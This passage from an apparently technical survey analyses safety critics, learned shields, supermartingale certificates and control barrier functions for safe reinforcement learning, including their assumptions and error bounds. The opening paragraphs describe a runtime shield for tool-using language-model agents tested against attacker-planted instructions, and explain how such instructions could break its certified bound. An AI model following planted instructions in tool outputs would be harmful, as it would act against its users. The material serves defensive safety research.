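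The closest counterpart to the robust-MDP shield is in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents via Data-Driven Robust Reachability* (October 2026), which builds a shield from logs and certifies a bound on the probability of unsafe behaviour whichever agent is in control. In its test task, the agent may change a live system only after obtaining confirmation. The logs came from a scripted agent, and the same shield then ran with several language models, in some episodes with instructions planted by an attacker. Without the shield, the share of unsafe episodes ranged from 0% to 84.7% across the models. For one small model, the shield raised the success rate from 3.3% to 38.7%.

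Reusing the shield with a new agent is sound only if the tools respond as they did in the logs. The shield also receives a short summary of the conversation instead of the full text, so two conversations with the same summary must carry the same risk. If a planted instruction changes what a tool does and the summary doesn't record it, the certified bound no longer applies.

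## Safety critics trained before the task

A safety critic estimates the risk of an action directly, so engineers don't need a model of the environment's transitions. It still has to learn from failures. In *Learning to be Safe*, Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020) suggest collecting them with a simulator, a slow-moving robot or a human supervisor, or from records of past accidents.

### Practising where failure is tolerable

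SQRL (safety Q-functions for reinforcement learning) trains an agent in two phases. In pre-training, the agent practises an easier task in an environment where it is allowed to fail. It learns a policy and a safety critic together, and its only information about safety is a signal I(s), which is 1 in a hazardous state and 0 elsewhere. In fine-tuning, the agent learns a new task while the critic restricts its actions.

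The critic's estimate Q(s, a) should satisfy a Bellman equation, which links the value at one step to the value at the next:

Q(s, a) = I(s) + (1 − I(s)) × γ × E[Q(s′, a′)]

Here s′ is the next state, a′ is the policy's next action, and E is the average over both. In a hazardous state Q is 1 and the episode ends. Elsewhere, Q is the average estimate one step later, multiplied by a discount factor γ that gives later failures less weight. With γ = 1, Q would be the probability that this policy ever fails after taking a. The values val(s, a) in earlier sections assumed the safest possible behaviour after a, whereas Q assumes the agent follows this particular policy.

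The mask removes every action whose estimate exceeds a threshold ε and renormalises the rest:

π̄(a|s) ∝ π(a|s) if Q(s, a) ≤ ε, and π̄(a|s) = 0 otherwise.

For continuous actions, the agent draws several candidates, discards those above the threshold and samples from the rest. If no candidate passes, it takes the one with the lowest estimated risk. The defaults are ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.7.

Srinivasan and colleagues had to choose which policy's risk the critic should estimate. If the critic is trained on data from the unsafe policies of early training, it rates even a cautious action as dangerous, because unsafe actions followed it. To avoid this, they collect the critic's data with the masked policy and favour actions with estimated risk just below the threshold, which give the most information about the boundary between safe and unsafe actions. In their implementation, however, the next action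 a′ in the Bellman equation comes from the unmasked policy, because with masked actions the critic at first overestimated risk so much that it rejected most safe actions.

### What the safety result assumes

Srinivasan and colleagues state that every policy the agent uses during fine-tuning has a discounted probability of failure of at most ε. They make four assumptions for this analysis, but not for their experiments:

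- The critic gives the true discounted probability of failure for every state and action the agent has experienced.
- Every transition into a hazardous state has a probability of either zero or more than ε.
- The pre-training data cover all states and actions that occur in fine-tuning.
- In every safe state, some action has a positive probability of leading to another safe state.

The second assumption is meant to ensure that an exact critic rejects any action that could cause an immediate failure. It excludes rare accidents, which are often the reason for wanting a shield. It is also too weak for its purpose, because the critic discounts the failure by one step. With the default settings, an action with a 0.12 chance of immediate failure has an estimate of 0.7 × 0.12 = 0.084 and passes the mask. The proof requires any nonzero chance of immediate failure to exceed ε/γ, about 0.14.

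The fourth assumption doesn't guarantee that any action passes the mask. In the ice grid with ε = 0.05, γ = 0.7 and an exact critic, every move on the ice has at least a 0.1 chance of ending in the pit, so every estimate there is at least 0.07 and the mask rejects them all. But stepping onto the ice from the start has an estimate of only 0.7 × 0.07 = 0.049, so the mask permits it. The robot can therefore reach a state with no permitted action even though all four assumptions hold, and its real risk is 0.1, twice the threshold. The budget shield avoids this because its bound β must pass the inductive test, which guarantees a permitted choice at every step.

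The list also omits an assumption that the theorem needs, which is that the transition probabilities are the same in pre-training and in the new task. The critic's "true" values are defined for the pre-training environment, but the method allows these probabilities to change. For example, a critic that is exact for dry ground would give wrong values on wet ground, even if its training data cover every position and every move.

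The experiments used three simulated tasks. In the first, an agent had to reach a goal beyond two lava pits, either over a narrow bridge between them or by a detour. With SQRL, it fell into a pit 1% of the time. In the second, a four-legged robot that could already walk at 0.3 metres per second had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5% of the time during learning, while a robot trained with soft actor-critic and no safety critic fell about three times as often. In the third, a five-fingered hand had to turn a cube. It dropped the cube less often with SQRL than with any other method, but the unrestricted agent became better at the task.

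Srinivasan and colleagues show total failures only as curves. These totals exclude pre-training, which lasted 500,000 steps for the walking robot. Each episode had at most 500 steps, so pre-training included at least 1,000 episodes in which the robot was allowed to fall.

### Handing control to a recovery policy

In *Recovery RL*, Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020) train the critic on a fixed set of recorded failures before the agent acts. To collect these failures for the navigation tasks, they place the agent at random positions and steer it into the nearest obstacle. They also train a recovery policy solely to lower the critic's estimate. When the agent proposes an action with an estimate above ε, the recovery policy acts instead. The critic and both policies continue to learn during the task.

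The agent's own policy is trained by crediting the action it proposed, which treats the filter as part of the environment. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues tested Recovery RL on six simulated tasks, with ten training runs each, and on one task with a physical surgical robot, with three runs. They scored each method by its ratio of successes to violations. Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method in simulation, where the comparison included SQRL, and 3 times on the physical robot. They reported total violations only as curves, as in the SQRL paper, but gave the exact number of unsafe examples in the recorded data.

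The recovery policy came in two versions, one that learned its actions directly and one that planned with a learned model of the dynamics. The last two columns of the table give the share of later violations that occurred while the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Recorded transitions | Unsafe transitions | Share with direct recovery | Share with planned recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
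| Navigation, first version | 8,000 | 455 | few violations | few violations |
| Navigation, second version | 8,000 | 778 | few violations | few violations |
| Maze | 10,000 | 1,163 | 83% | 86% |
| Lifting a block from a group | 20,000 | 363 | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 20,000 | 896 | 55% | 27% |
| Maze with camera images | 20,000 | 3,466 | 72% | 58% |
| Surgical robot avoiding obstacles | 6,000 | 649 | 0% | not tested |

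In the first block-lifting task, the critic's estimate exceeded the threshold before almost every violation, but either the warning came too late or the recovery policy couldn't use it. On the surgical robot, the estimate never exceeded the threshold before a violation. A better recovery policy would therefore have helped in the block-lifting task but not on the surgical robot.

Performance dropped sharply without pre-training on data that included recorded failures, although 1,000 transitions were enough for good results in the block-lifting task. Only about 18 of those transitions would be unsafe at the rate in the full data set. However, toppling a nearby block is a common and fairly uniform failure, so this result provides little evidence about rare hazards.

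### Hazards missing from the data

Like an estimated model, a critic can miss a rare hazard. If a hazard occurs once in 100,000 steps, a data set of 20,000 transitions has an 82% chance of containing no example of it, but an agent that trains for a million steps should meet it about ten times.

A data set can also omit ordinary actions. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes critics trained on data from a policy whose only goal is safety. Such a policy may never pick up a bag, so the critic learns almost nothing about the risk of dragging one across a table. The task requires such actions, so the critic has to rate them at deployment.

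A critic that also estimates its own uncertainty can flag some of these gaps. Shithil and Liu (2026), in *SEVI*, trained one that blocks an action if the estimated risk or the uncertainty is too high. When they increased the training data for one dangerous region from 20 runs to 200, the uncertainty there fell steadily, as it should. They also compared their critic with an SQRL-style critic on three tasks: removing the middle block from a stack, fitting a nut onto a peg, and inserting a USB plug with a physical robot. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of unsafe runs the critic detected and the second is the share of safe runs it wrongly flagged.

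| Task | SQRL-style critic, familiar conditions | SQRL-style critic, changed conditions | Critic with uncertainty, familiar conditions | Critic with uncertainty, changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block | 77%; 7% | 61%; 29% | 92%; 6% | 73%; 12% |
| Nut | 23%; 19% | 38%; 41% | 66%; 17% | 48%; 17% |
| USB plug | 58%; 19% | 51%; 35% | 82%; 14% | 57%; 9% |

In the nut task, where the robot can fail while grasping, carrying or inserting, the SQRL-style critic did little better than chance even under familiar conditions.

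The new critic also reduced unsafe events during training. In three-hour sessions with the USB plug, the robot had an average of 56 unsafe events without a filter, 35 with the SQRL-style critic and 15 with the new one. In the nut task, the corresponding figures were 450, 358 and 310. Both filters used the same recovery policy, so the improvement came from the critic and its use of uncertainty. Shithil and Liu state that their method does not guarantee zero violations, and under changed conditions their critic still missed 43% of the unsafe runs with the USB plug.

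### When the environment changes

Those tests made only modest changes, such as adding objects to the view or using a different cable layout. Medicine is a harder case because patients differ in ways that an agent can't observe. In *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) trained eight safe learning algorithms to recommend insulin and meals to simulated people with diabetes. Policies that met their safety limits on the training patients often violated those limits on new patients.

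A shield added at deployment predicted each patient's blood glucose with a learned model that adapted to that patient's history. It increased the time patients spent in the healthy range by 13–14% for CPO and PPO-Lag, two of the stronger algorithms. But the shield only reduces the probability of unsafe actions and doesn't bring it to zero. Its predictive check also pauses when glucose is between 60 and 80 mg/dL, a range centered on the clinical limit for low blood sugar, because small errors there caused repeated, unnecessary corrections.

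A changed environment can also cause false alarms. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) compares a critic that rates the next state predicted by a fixed model with one that rates the state and action directly. When the real dynamics no longer matched the model, the first critic sometimes greatly overestimated the risk, and the shield made unnecessary corrections. The second critic performed better after the change.

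### A filter for a different robot body

*CrossSafe* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) tested whether a filter trained on some robots also works on another. The same hand movement can be safe for one robot and make another hit something with its elbow. The critic therefore receives a description of each arm link, including the link's position, its velocity and the direction of nearby objects. The number of links can vary, so the same network works for arms with six or seven joints.

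The critic learns a score based on the smallest future distance between the robot and an obstacle, rather than a probability of collision. If a proposed action has a negative score, which predicts a collision, a learned safety policy takes over. The experiments used five simulated two-armed robots and five tasks, such as stacking blocks. An obstacle always stood in the robot's path, and the planner that proposed the movements did not account for it. Tabbara and colleagues trained five filters, each on four of the robots, and tested every filter on all five robots.

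| Robot | Collisions without filter | Robot included in training | Robot left out of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARX-X5 | 75.2% | 42.5% | 40.0% |
| Aloha-AgileX | 66.4% | 13.3% | 44.4% |
| Piper | 51.6% | 29.3% | 56.0% |
| Franka-Panda | 66.0% | 57.1% | 60.4% |
| UR5-WSG | 61.2% | 56.9% | 48.4% |
| Average | 64.1% | 39.8% | 49.8% |

On average, some of the benefit carried over to a new robot. Results for individual robots are less certain, because each figure in the last column comes from one trained filter and 250 episodes. Two robots collided less often when they were left out of training than when they were included, which suggests that the trained filters differed considerably by chance. The increase for Piper, from 51.6% to 56.0%, is small enough that it could also be due to chance.

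Training on several robots seemed to help. Filters trained on only one robot had a collision rate of 54.4% on the others, compared with 49.8% for those trained on four. The filters also lowered the task success rate, from 32.2% without a filter to 23.7% on the training robots and 29.4% on the new ones. Tabbara and colleagues say that their filter provides no formal guarantee and that the collision rates remain relatively high.

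### New policies and the errors they find

Even in an unchanged environment, a critic estimates risk under the policy that produced its data. Suppose a robot in pre-training nearly always turned back after approaching a ledge. The critic therefore assigns a low risk to approaching the ledge. If the new task rewards walking along the ledge, the robot may take many steps that the mask allows individually but whose risks add up.

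Engineers can keep updating the critic as the policy changes, but the critic may then forget dangers that the agent no longer encounters. *FAITH* (2026) describes a filter that continues to train on old unsafe and near-unsafe transitions to prevent this. Its safety lemma applies to an ideal filter and, as the paper notes, does not guarantee the safety of the learned one.

The agent's learning also makes a critic's errors more harmful than their average size suggests. Suppose a task has twenty shortcuts that each carry a risk of 0.15, the threshold is 0.1, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05. Each shortcut has a 16% chance of passing the mask by mistake, so the chance that at least one passes is 97%. An agent that explores widely will find it and, if it yields high reward, will use it in every episode. The critic can correct the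 mistake after enough failures only if it keeps learning during the task.

Thananjeyan and colleagues train two critics and use the higher estimate of risk, as do Shithil and Liu. This makes underestimating risk less likely, but it doesn't help when both critics lack the same data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) gives an example with a cart that balances a pole while moving to a goal. The task policy steered the cart towards states that the safety policy had seldom visited in pre-training. The agent switched to the safety policy before the failure, but the safety policy couldn't prevent it.

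The fallbacks in these methods share a weakness with the latent safety filter described earlier, in that their actions don't need the critic's approval. When no candidate passes, SQRL takes the least risky one, and Recovery RL uses its recovery policy. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* makes a fixed number of small adjustments to the proposed action to look for an acceptable one nearby, and uses a learned fallback policy if it finds none.

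### Failures far in the future

If a failure is certain to happen in 300 steps, a critic with a discount factor of 0.99 gives it a value of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.05. With a threshold of 0.1, the mask permits an action that leads to this failure, even if the critic is exact and no later action can prevent the failure.

Learning is unreliable without the discount. As with the goal cell in interval iteration, the undiscounted equation allows any value for a safe state that leads only back to itself. With γ = 0.99, that value must equal 0.99 times itself, so it must be zero. *λ-Reachability* (2026) gives the general reason, for a related safety equation, that discounting makes each update a contraction, which shrinks the differences between estimates and leaves a unique solution.

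*Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) shows that discounted risk is exactly the probability of a failure before the end of an episode that stops at random, with probability 1 − γ after each step. With γ = 0.99, such an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so the critic's estimate can be far below the probability of a failure in a real episode of 1,000 steps.

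The early methods discounted much more steeply. With SQRL's default settings, a failure that is certain to occur in seven steps has a value of 0.7⁷, or about 0.08, so the mask allows the action that leads to it. In the Recovery RL experiments, γ ranged from 0.5 to 0.85, and a certain failure passed once it was three to nine steps away, depending on the task. Steep discounting, like a short lookahead, is enough only if the agent can still avert a failure within those few steps. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that too high a discount factor raised the estimates across so many states that safe ones were hard to tell from unsafe ones.

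Tabbara and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.9 with 25 decisions per second, so a collision one second ahead has a weight of 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, in the critic's score. Raising the discount factor would give distant failures more weight, but it would also let the critic's errors accumulate over more steps.

### A budget shield with a learned critic

The method in *ProSh*, from October 2025, makes that trade-off explicit. It combines the risk budget from an earlier section with a learned critic, so it needs no transition probabilities. Its budget limits the expected discounted cost, and its critic Q_b estimates the lowest cost that any policy can achieve after an action. The shield works as follows:

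1. The agent proposes a probability for each of two actions and declares a budget for each.
2. If a declared budget is lower than the critic's estimate for that action, the shield raises it to the estimate.
3. If the discounted average of these budgets is within the remaining budget, the proposal stands. Otherwise, the shield mixes in a backup action, the one with the lowest estimated cost, with just enough probability to bring the average down.
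4. If the remaining budget doesn't cover even the backup action, the agent takes the backup action with certainty.

After the agent takes action a and reaches state s′, its new budget is the budget for a, minus the estimate for a, plus the lowest estimate in s′. Every possible next state therefore receives its own lowest estimate plus the same surplus. As the two-branch example showed, a fixed rule like this interferes with some safe policies when the environment is random. The method's near-optimality theorem covers only deterministic environments.

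If a critic underestimates the risk of the ice by half, the robot can take up to twice the permitted risk, as it can with an estimated model.

*ProSh* bounds the total effect of such errors. Let Δ be the critic's largest error over all states and actions. Each budget update uses one estimate for the action and another for the next state, so it can be wrong by up to 2Δ. Adding up these errors with the discount gives

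2Δ × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2Δ / (1 − γ).

The expected cost can therefore exceed the starting budget by at most this amount, provided that budget is at least the critic's initial estimate of the minimum cost. With γ = 0.99 and an error of 0.01, the bound is 2. If the cost is the probability of a violation, this bound is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.01 with the same γ requires an error of at most 0.00005.

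A higher discount factor makes the requirement stricter. For a failure 1,000 steps ahead to keep 90% of its weight, γ must be about 0.9999. The largest error must then be below about one in two million to keep the bound at 0.01.

The paper states the result more than once, with different constants. The table gives the excess over the budget for γ = 0.99 and Δ = 0.01.

| Statement | Excess over the budget | Value |
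|---|---|---|
| Main safety theorem | 2Δ / (1 − γ) | 2.00 |
| Same theorem in the appendix | 2Δ / (1 − γ), with the budget divided by γ | 2.00 plus about 1% of the budget |
| Guarantee for the learning algorithm | 2γΔ / (1 − γ) | 1.98 |
| Summary of the theory | 2Δ + Δ / (1 − γ) | 1.02 |
| Remark on the critic's convergence | γΔ / (1 − γ) | 0.99 |

The appendix version matches the recursion in the proof, so it is the safest to use. The differences hardly matter in practice, because all five versions grow in proportion to Δ / (1 − γ).

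Exploration adds another term to the bound because, during training, the algorithm adds noise to the action after the shield has approved it. The appendix models this noise as a small probability ξ of following an arbitrary policy at each step. With ξ = 0.01, a cost of at most 1 per step and the experiments' discount factor of 0.995, the term can be as large as 134. The suggested remedy is to subtract it from the starting budget, but the cost limits in the experiments were only 5 and 10. The implementation adds Gaussian noise to every action, which doesn't fit the assumption of a small ξ.

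### Why test data don't reveal the largest error

The bound depends on the critic's largest error in any state. If engineers test 10,000 randomly chosen state-action pairs and find no error above 0.00005, they can conclude with 95% confidence that larger errors affect fewer than about 0.03% of pairs. But those errors could be of any size, and an agent seeking reward may visit the affected pairs in every episode.

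A test run shows only whether the agent failed, so engineers have to estimate the probability of failure from many runs. For even one pair, measuring a risk of about 0.1 to within 0.00005 takes roughly 140 million runs from the same state. Those runs would also have to follow the safest possible policy, because Q_b is supposed to estimate the minimal cost, and nobody knows that policy in advance.

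*ProSh* cites several results under which Δ shrinks to zero, for example when exact Q-learning with a table of values explores enough. Exploring enough includes trying the dangerous actions. These results describe the limit of infinite training, so they don't give a value of Δ for a critic after a finite amount of training.

### Results in six environments

The experiments used six simulated tasks from Safety Gymnasium, a standard collection for testing safe learning, with three random seeds each. The safety cost rose by one unit for each time step above a speed limit in the running and hopping tasks, and for contact with an obstacle or a forbidden zone in the navigation tasks.

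| Task | Cost limit | Cost with the learned shield | Comparison with other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running robot | 10 | within the limit throughout | more reward than CPO, FOCOPS and PPO-Saute |
| Hopping robot | 10 | within the limit throughout | PPO-Saute also safe, with the highest reward |
| Point robot, circling | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | PPO-Saute also safe, with less reward |
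| Car, circling | 10 | within the limit after a few steps | CPO and FOCOPS unsafe, with slightly more reward |
| Point robot, reaching a goal | 5 | unsafe, though below the limit on average | only PPO-Saute safe, with almost no reward |
| Car, reaching a goal | 5 | over the limit if the spread between seeds is included | only PPO-Saute always safe, with almost no reward |

PPO-Saute also tracks a remaining budget, but instead of restricting the agent's actions, it changes the reward to discourage exceeding that budget. FOCOPS, like CPO, limits expected cost without a shield.

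The learned shield generally did well on the test, but the test's standard is loose, since an average cost of 10 can mean ten or more bad steps in every episode. The theorem also adds little. With a discount factor of 0.995 and a cost of at most 1 per step, the total discounted cost cannot exceed 200, so for a limit of 10 the bound is informative only if the critic's largest error is below about 0.48. The paper does not report that error.

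*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* tests a filter that checks actions with rollouts and has a strict guarantee. There were no violations during training with this filter in two tasks, each run with five seeds.

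## Proving or calibrating a learned safety filter

A safety certificate is a trained function that satisfies a few inequalities in every state. If engineers can check that these inequalities hold, they alone bound the probability of a violation. Engineers then don't need to know the critic's largest error, which testing can't reveal.

### A function that bounds the risk

Let B be a function on states with three properties:

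- B is never negative.
- B is at least 1 in every hazardous state.
- From any other state s, no permitted action a raises B on average: Σ P(s′ | s, a) × B(s′) ≤ B(s), where the sum runs over the next states s′.

The probability of ever reaching a hazardous state is then at most B(s₀), the value at the start. To see why, suppose that each episode stops at its first hazardous state. An agent that samples among permitted actions gets an average of expected values that are all at most B(s), so its sampling can't raise B either. Applying this T times gives E[B(s_T)] ≤ B(s₀), where E is the average over all episodes. Episodes that have stopped in a hazardous state contribute at least 1 each to that average, and the others contribute at least 0. Therefore

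P(violation within T steps) ≤ E[B(s_T)] ≤ B(s₀).

The right-hand side doesn't depend on T, so the bound holds for episodes of any length. This result is a form of Ville's inequality for supermartingales, which are processes that never rise on average. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) states the inequality for a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1, which has a probability of at most δ of ever reaching 1/δ.

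Suppose the shield on the ice grid permits every move on dry ground but only the move east on the ice. Let B be 0.1 in the dry cells and on the ice, 0 at the goal and 1 in the pit. Moves on dry ground never lead to a higher value, and crossing the ice gives an expected value of 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. So the risk is at most 0.1 for any agent, and exactly 0.1 for a robot that crosses the ice.

If the shield also permits the move west from the ice, the robot can step on and off the ice forever. B at the start must then be at least B on the ice, which must be at least 0.1 + 0.9 × B at the start. Only values of 1 or more satisfy both conditions, so the bound correctly becomes useless.

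The inductive test for β in the budget shield required only one suitable action in each state, but a certificate requires every permitted action to pass. Engineers can ensure this by building the shield from B, so that it permits only actions that don't raise B on average. If B is the minimal risk, this shield keeps the robot off the ice, and the bound at the start is zero. The remaining risk budget is also a certificate over pairs of state and budget, because its conditions are the three properties required of a certificate.

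### Small errors and long episodes

Suppose B may rise by up to c at each step, because the function or the model is slightly wrong. Each of the T averaging steps can then add c, and the bound becomes

P(violation within T steps) ≤ B(s₀) + cT.

With B(s₀) = 0.01 and c = 0.0001, the bound is 0.02 over 100 steps, 0.11 over 1,000 and more than 1 over 10,000. Keeping it at 0.02 over 10,000 steps requires c to be at most 0.000001. No positive c gives a useful bound over an unlimited number of steps. The critic-error bound in *ProSh* has the same form, with 1/(1 − γ) in place of T.

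The extra term can reflect a real risk. Suppose a robot is on apparently safe ground, where B is 0, but has an overlooked fault that destroys it with probability 0.0001 per step. B then rises by 0.0001 on average, and the probability of a violation over 1,000 steps is 0.095, close to the 0.1 that the formula gives. A certificate that falls by some margin at each step can absorb an error up to the size of that margin.

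### Checking every state

According to *Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks* (2023), a neural network certificate approximates the true probability better than a linear one, and adding neurons tightens the bound further. But a network that satisfies the certificate's inequalities at a million sampled points may still violate them between those points.

In *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024) close these gaps with a grid. Their certificate V is at most 1 at the start and at least 1/(1 − ρ) in unsafe states, where ρ is the required probability of reaching a target safely. Outside the target, V must fall on average by a fixed positive amount wherever it is below 1/(1 − ρ). Multiplying V by 1 − ρ gives a function B as above. This fixed decrease also ensures that the system reaches the target,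 because a non-negative function can't fall by a fixed amount forever.

A learner trains V, and a verifier then divides the states into small cells. In each cell, the verifier checks that the average next value of V from the centre is below the lowest value of V in the cell by a margin of τK, where τ is the cell size and K limits how fast the average next value can change as the state changes. This margin is enough to cover every other point in the cell. With K = 20 and τ = 0.001, it is 0.02. The verifier also divides the possible disturbances into cells and assumes the worst disturbance in each. If a cell of states fails the check, the verifier splits it or returns it to the learner as a counterexample.

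The verifier bounds the lowest value of V in a cell using interval bound propagation, which passes ranges instead of numbers through the network. For example, a tiny network might compute max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) for x between 0 and 1. The first part lies between 0 and 1 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the calculated range is −0.5 to 1. The true range is 0 to 0.5. The calculated range is too wide because the method bounds the two parts separately, even though both depend on the same x. Splitting the range of x at 0.5 gives output ranges of 0 to 0.5 for the lower half and 0 to 1 for the upper half, which proves that the output is never negative.

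Strict safety requirements force the check to use very small cells. If the starting and unsafe states are one unit apart and ρ is 99.9999%, V has to rise from at most 1 to at least a million over that distance. K is then at least about a million for typical dynamics, and cells near the start must be narrower than a millionth of a unit. Badings and colleagues therefore train the logarithm of V, which only has to rise by 13.8. This change and tighter estimates of how fast the networks can change let them verify probabilities as high as 99.9999%. This method can't reach 100%, because V would have to be infinite in unsafe states.

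Their proof covers one deterministic policy with known dynamics and bounded disturbances. An agent that samples its actions or continues to learn would need a new check, unless the certificate also serves as a shield. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) extends the approach to systems that evolve in continuous time under random disturbances. The method trains the network on samples of the dynamics, then uses interval bounds to prove a lower limit on the probability of meeting the requirement.

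*Certifying Almost-Sure Reachability in Unknown MDPs* (2026) shows that samples alone can't certify that an agent reaches its goal with probability 1. Knowing a minimum probability for every possible transition (the p_min of an earlier section) makes a checkable certificate possible.

### Turning a critic into a certificate

Reinforcement learning already trains functions on states, so a critic might also serve as the certificate, with no need to train a separate one. In *Value Functions as Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate, Contro and colleagues (2026) prove that this is possible in principle. They assign a reward of 1 to each step in a chosen set of states, such as those from which the policy will never break the requirement. The discounted value V is then at most 1/(1 − γ), and W = 1/(1 − γ) − V falls on average until the agent reaches the set. The result also covers stochastic policies,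 provided they meet the requirement with probability 1.

If the agent needs at most H steps on average to reach the set, W falls by at least (1 − γ)γ^(H−1) per step. With γ = 0.99 and H = 100, this is about 0.0037, on a scale from 0 to 100. With H = 1,000, it is about 0.0000004, so a tiny error in a trained critic could mask this decrease and make the check fail. Abate and colleagues avoided such errors in their experiments by solving the value equations directly on a small grid world. They then checked the certificate's conditions and confirmed the probabilities with the model checker PRISM.

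### Barrier functions and Hamilton-Jacobi values

Control engineers more often use a control barrier function h, which is non-negative only in states that meet the safety requirement. At every such state, some available action must satisfy

h(next state) ≥ (1 − γ) × h(present state),

where γ is between 0 and 1 and is not a discount factor. The safety margin h may shrink by at most a share γ at each step, so it never becomes negative. A filter usually projects the agent's proposal onto the actions that satisfy the inequality.

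For the braking car from an earlier section, h can be the distance to the wall minus the stopping distance. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, h is 2. Coasting for 0.1 seconds reduces it to 1, which the filter permits with γ = 0.5. With γ = 0.1, h must stay at 1.8 or more, and the car has to brake at about 4 m/s² out of a possible 5. A small γ makes the car slow down earlier and more gently.

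A Hamilton-Jacobi safety value is the smallest margin the system will ever have if it acts as safely as possible from now on. For the car, this is the distance left after full braking, which is again h. A negative value means that no action can prevent a crash. Tabbara and colleagues' critic for robot arms learns a score of this kind. Nobody can calculate these values exactly for complex systems, and a trained network that approximates them needs its own check.

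*Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) checks the barrier condition over small triangles or their higher-dimensional equivalents. In each region, it bounds the network, its gradient and the system's dynamics above and below with linear functions. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner, so checking the corners covers the whole region. If the result is inconclusive, the method splits the region along its longest edge. The table compares the method with dReal, a solver that reasons about the exact formulas, on six benchmark systems.

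| Layer widths | Regions examined | Time with linear bounds | Time with dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 64 | 1,432 | 1.7 s | 635 s |
| 64, 64 | 3,554 | 5.8 s | 1,820 s |
| 64, 64 | 25,446 | 25 s | timed out |
| 128, 256, 128 | 9,142 | 145 s | timed out |
| 64, 64, 8 | 4,608 | 5.9 s | not applicable |
| 64, 64 | 3,026,098 | 2,147 s | not applicable |

The method completely verified all six networks on a consumer graphics card with 6 gigabytes of memory. One of the smallest networks, in the last row, took 36 minutes and three million regions, so network size isn't the only difficulty. The proofs apply to known, deterministic systems.

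With random disturbances, a system can satisfy a barrier condition on the average and still have a substantial chance of leaving the safe set. For example, the margin averages 1 metre if there is a 90% chance that it is 1.3 metres and a 10% chance that the system is 1.7 metres past the limit. *Distributed Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Uncertain Discrete-Time Systems* (Lederer, Noorani and Krause, 2025) replaces the average with a measure that gives bad outcomes exponentially more weight. Its condition limits the chance of leaving the safe set at each step to e^(−βε), where β sets that weight and ε is a required margin. With βε = 7, the limit is about 0.0009 per step, and the guaranteed probability of staying safe for 1,000 steps is only about 40%. The method also assumes a known probability distribution over the possible dynamics.

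### A margin for learning errors

If engineers know the maximum error of a trained barrier, they can make the filter stricter by a corresponding amount. *State-action control barrier functions* (He, Shi et al., 2023) trains a function Q that rates each pair of state and action, where a value of 0 or below means the action is safe. If the trained Q differs from the true Q by at most Δ everywhere, a filter with no margin can let the system exceed its safety constraint by up to Δ. The system may also reach a state where the filter finds no permitted action.

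One remedy is to train on a stricter barrier, for which every safe state has an action with a true value of −λ or lower. The filter then accepts any action whose learned value is at most −λ + Δ, where Δ bounds the learning error. The best action always passes because its learned value is at most Δ above its true value. Any action that passes has a true value of at most −λ + 2Δ, which is no higher than 0 if λ is at least 2Δ. A margin of twice the learning error therefore guarantees that the filter accepts at least one action in every safe state and that every action it accepts is safe.

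He and colleagues tested the filters on an inverted pendulum between elastic walls, a system with two state variables. They ran it for 50 steps from each of 551 states near the edge of the safe set. The table gives the share of safe runs for each of three controllers used with the filter.

| Filter | Imitation of a predictive controller | Reinforcement learning | Linear controller |
|---|---|---|---|
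| None | 63.5% | 36.7% | 57.0% |
| Standard neural barrier | 63.5% | 39.9% | 57.2% |
| State-action barrier, no margin | 70.1% | 47.2% | 65.5% |
| State-action barrier, λ margin | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| The same with an unrestricted network | 96.9% | 92.2% | 94.6% |

The first two state-action filters use a network that is quadratic in the action, so a computer can quickly find the closest permitted action. They took about 1 millisecond per step, compared with 38 for a predictive controller that was also perfectly safe. The unrestricted network could represent more functions, but the optimisation software sometimes failed to find a good solution, which the theorem assumes never happens.

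Engineers have to supply Δ, since the theorem only assumes that it exists. He and colleagues suggest measuring the error at sampled points, then using statistics or a known limit on how fast the functions can change to extend the result to the whole region. The pendulum's margin λ was 0.05, so Δ could be at most 0.025 for every state and action in the region. If the model of the dynamics is also wrong, λ must increase further, in proportion to the largest error in the predicted next state.

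*Learning State-Action Control Barrier Functions for Model-Free Control under Constraints* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes a later version that needs no model. It starts from an existing safe controller, learns from recorded transitions, and requires a margin of 2ε/(1 − β), where ε is the learning error and β is the share of the safety margin that must remain after each step. The required margin is about 2.2 times the error when β = 0.1 and 200 times when β = 0.99.

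They tested this on a simulated car with four state variables driving among obstacles. The error at the training points was at most 0.083, which requires a margin of 0.184, and they used 0.2. They applied this error limit to the remaining states "with high confidence" using Hoeffding's inequality, a statistical result about averages of independent samples. But the theorem requires the limit to hold in every state, which samples can't show. The points were also used to train the network, so they are not independent evidence.

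He et al. exclude barriers trained by reinforcement learning from the guarantee. Without a discount factor, errors in these barriers could grow without limit. Collecting their training data involves safety violations, as it does for critics.

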